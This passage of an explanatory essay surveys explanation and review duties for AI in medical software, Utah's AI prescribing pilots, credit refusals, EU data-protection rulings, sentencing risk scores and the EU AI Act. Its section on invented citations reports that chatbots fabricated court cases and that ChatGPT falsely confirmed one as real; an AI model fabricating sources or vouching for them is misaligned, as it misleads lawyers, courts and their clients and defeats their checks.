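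## What do medicine, credit and the courts require?

Medical regulators mostly want evidence that a system works. Credit laws require lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone, and courts expect lawyers to check their sources. As a result, a rejected borrower in the US has a right to reasons, but a patient whose scan an AI has misread usually has no right to know how the software reached its result.

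### Medical software

To sell AI software as a medical device in the US, a company usually has to convince the FDA that the software is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. The company submits test results and a label describing the intended use, and must report serious injuries after the device goes on sale. It doesn't have to show how the model reaches each output. The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise requires clinical evidence, instructions for use and monitoring after sale.

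In the US, software that explains its advice can be exempt from these rules. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA (2026) explained in January how it interprets the exemption. Exempt software can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, advise professionals rather than patients, and let those professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't rely primarily on the advice itself.

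The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the doctor relevant facts about the patient and identify any that are missing. This "basis" combines reasons, test results and sources such as treatment guidelines. Developers don't have to prove that the reasons match what happened inside the model, and the guidance isn't binding.

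The FDA applies its medical device rules to programs that advise on urgent decisions, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the advice. For example, it regulates a program that predicts a heart disease event within the next 24 hours. It doesn't intend to enforce the rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

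The exemption makes sense for a program that matches a diagnosis to a published guideline, since a doctor can read the guideline. It is riskier for a program that makes statistical predictions. In experiments, explanations haven't generally helped people catch an AI's mistakes, so the exemption may replace a performance test with a safeguard that often fails.

Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about such tools. Since January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users a label listing 31 facts about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. This requirement ends on December 28, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on AI in health care. The federal office responsible argued that clinicians rarely opened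 the labels during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment.

Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some replied that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. This is a good objection, because a committee can assess a validation study before the hospital buys the tool, while a doctor on a night shift can't. Hospitals can still use their contracts to demand the 31 facts, though a small clinic may struggle to get them.

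The same post shows that records of human review can reveal how often clinicians disagree with an AI. In a Medicare pilot in Texas, an AI approved 62% of requests for treatment, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. So clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public knows this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

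### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which it trusts an AI more as the AI builds up a track record. Adults with mild to moderate acne can get a prescription for a cream or other topical treatment from Nolla Health without seeing a doctor. They fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the AI chooses from a list of approved treatments.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

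ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports the company's account, which differs in some details. Two physicians check each early prescription, while the final-stage review covers a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes to a human. The system can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with it 95% of the time, no patient has a serious adverse event and the state approves in writing.

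This is a sensible way to start, because acne is a low-risk condition and mistakes in the first stage should be caught before they reach anyone. But by the previous section's calculation for clean records, even 500 patients without a serious adverse event would not rule out a 0.6% rate of such events. Nolla also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. Some of that agreement may be overreliance if the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own, and agreement doesn't show whether anyone's acne improved. The state may learn more about that from the company's monthly reports, which cover patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

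Nolla's chief medical advisor hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using it to treat flu and urinary tract infections. A good record with adult acne would be weak evidence that the service would work well for younger patients or for those illnesses.

In Utah's earlier pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then about 10% of later ones, as Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan and consult specialists. Board members did help develop the acne pilot.

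The acne pilot also raises a question of federal law, because Utah can waive its own licensing rules but not the FDA's. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO's article whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. Under the January guidance it appears to be a device, because it analyses images for a medical purpose and serves patients directly, but the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software.

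The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the deal is not an endorsement and forbids Nolla to imply otherwise in its advertising. This matters because patients in choice experiments gave a lot of weight to official approval, and some may see the pilot as Utah's endorsement of the AI. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

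On November 24, the same office published a draft law that is stricter about human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that a licensed provider would have to evaluate each output for the particular patient before it reaches them, with the power to reject it. Review wouldn't count as meaningful if the provider checked only a sample, checked outputs afterwards or had too little time to judge them. The second and third stages of the acne pilot would fail this test. Systems that fail it could operate only under a special agreement with the state, and no agreement could waive liability for malpractice.

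The draft would also protect doctors who act on a wrong output, as long as nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. A system that explains more could therefore leave doctors less protected, because a jury can expect them to have noticed more mistakes, even though people in experiments often miss such mistakes.

What jurors know about a system's record also affects how they judge a case. In a study that the post describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI involved, 56.3% sided with the patient. This rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when the participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

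### Credit refusals

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Writing that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan.

If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

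The reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on the rules lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or what would have led to approval, so an applicant whose notice mentions debts doesn't know how much to pay off.

Lenders also have some choice over which reasons to report. The commentary allows them to compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different answers for the same file:

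| | Points for income | Points for debts |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 12 |
| Average of those who just passed | 30 | 20 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 18 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's biggest shortfall is on income (10 points against 8). Compared with all applicants, it is on debts (6 points against 2). Both reasons are true, but the applicant might respond differently to each.

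A lender that refuses someone credit must give reasons, however complex its model is. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said this in 2022 guidance, but the duty comes from the law itself. A bank can't reliably comply if it can't work out why its model refused someone.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, meaning those made without real human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects. People can also ask for a human to step in and contest the result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules simply by having a loan officer sign off on every score.

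In February 2025, the court explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that CK's finances weren't good enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, but the agency resisted, citing trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the agency had told CK too little, but the authority responsible for enforcing that judgment refused to act. CK then went to a court in Vienna, which referred the case to the EU court.

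The EU court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a list of every computational step would not be enough. The agency could meet the requirement by telling CK how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

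The court also ruled that companies can't withhold this information just by calling it a trade secret. If they believe it is protected, they have to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs their interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. EU countries can't replace this case-by-case decision with a law that normally puts trade secrets first, as Austria did. This is a reasonable compromise, although an applicant who doesn't get to see everything has to trust the authority or court that did.

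The right is also hard to use. CK had to go to a regulator, two Austrian courts and the EU's highest court over a phone contract worth €10 a month. Most people would have switched to another phone company rather than pursue the case.

### Invented citations

Lawyers have kept filing documents that cite cases invented by chatbots, even though courts ought to be an ideal place for source attribution. A legal filing cites its sources, anyone with access to a legal database can look them up in minutes, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to do so.

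In *Mata v. Avianca*, the US case with six invented citations, the judge imposed a $5,000 fine in 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Under US federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Asking the same chatbot to confirm its own citation clearly doesn't meet that standard.

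Penalties have since become more severe. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after concluding that fines weren't deterring people. That September, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were made up. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. England's High Court considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cited cases didn't exist, and warned that lawyers could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

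The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known count, a database that listed more than 500 cases worldwide by the end of 2025. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it excludes invented citations that nobody checked. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer, who may have no access to a legal database and no training in using one.

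Judges can miss invented cases too. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that didn't exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order. An appeals court overturned it in 2025, but only after the wife appealed.

### Risk scores in sentencing and parole

US law gives criminal defendants facing prison less explanation than it gives borrowers, although defendants need it more. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected that nobody could challenge how the score was calculated because the program's maker kept its method secret.

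The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, partly because Loomis could check the public records and his own answers to the questionnaire. But it barred them from using the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and required a written warning about the program's limits. The warning must say, among other things, that the score is based on group data, so it may correctly identify a group of high-risk offenders without showing whether a particular member will reoffend.

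Checking the answers isn't always enough to challenge a score. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, was refused parole after receiving a high COMPAS score. He found a mistake in one of the answers but couldn't show how much it had raised the score, because the company didn't disclose how the program weighted each answer. With a published points system, he could have corrected the answer and added up the points again.

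### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers parts of all three fields. Its list of stand-alone high-risk systems includes credit scoring, as FEDIL notes, as well as software that helps judges interpret the law and some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending. AI in many medical devices counts as high-risk under separate rules for regulated products. The list doesn't include law firms' research chatbots, so the Act does little about invented citations in filings.

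Most duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| Part of the Act | What it requires | Who receives the information | Applies from |
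|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output | Organisations that use the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance over the system's lifetime | Users of the system get the accuracy figures; regulators can check them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Telling people that a stand-alone high-risk system is involved in a decision about them | The person affected | December 2027 |
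| Article 86 | Explaining the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected, on request | August 2026, but see below |

It is unclear when Article 86, the right to an explanation, takes effect. SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the amendments didn't postpone Article 86, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027. A bank could therefore argue that it doesn't have to give explanations before then, and the courts may have to settle the question.

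Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. It also excludes AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A rejected borrower can therefore ask for an explanation under the Act, but a patient generally can't ask for one about software that read a scan.

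### Who can use the information

Only some of these duties give the public something to act on. Borrowers can dispute a false reason or correct their credit file, and Article 86 should let more people question decisions that involve AI. The duty to check citations protects a lawyer's clients, who would otherwise pay for a brief that a court throws out.

Most of the other information goes to professionals and regulators. Patients don't see the full evidence behind a device, and the instructions required by Article 13 go to the hospital or bank. This is often better, because a patient with a suspected stroke has no use for a validation study. But it protects the patient only if somebody at the hospital reads the study, checks that it covers patients like the hospital's own, and has the authority to switch the software off.
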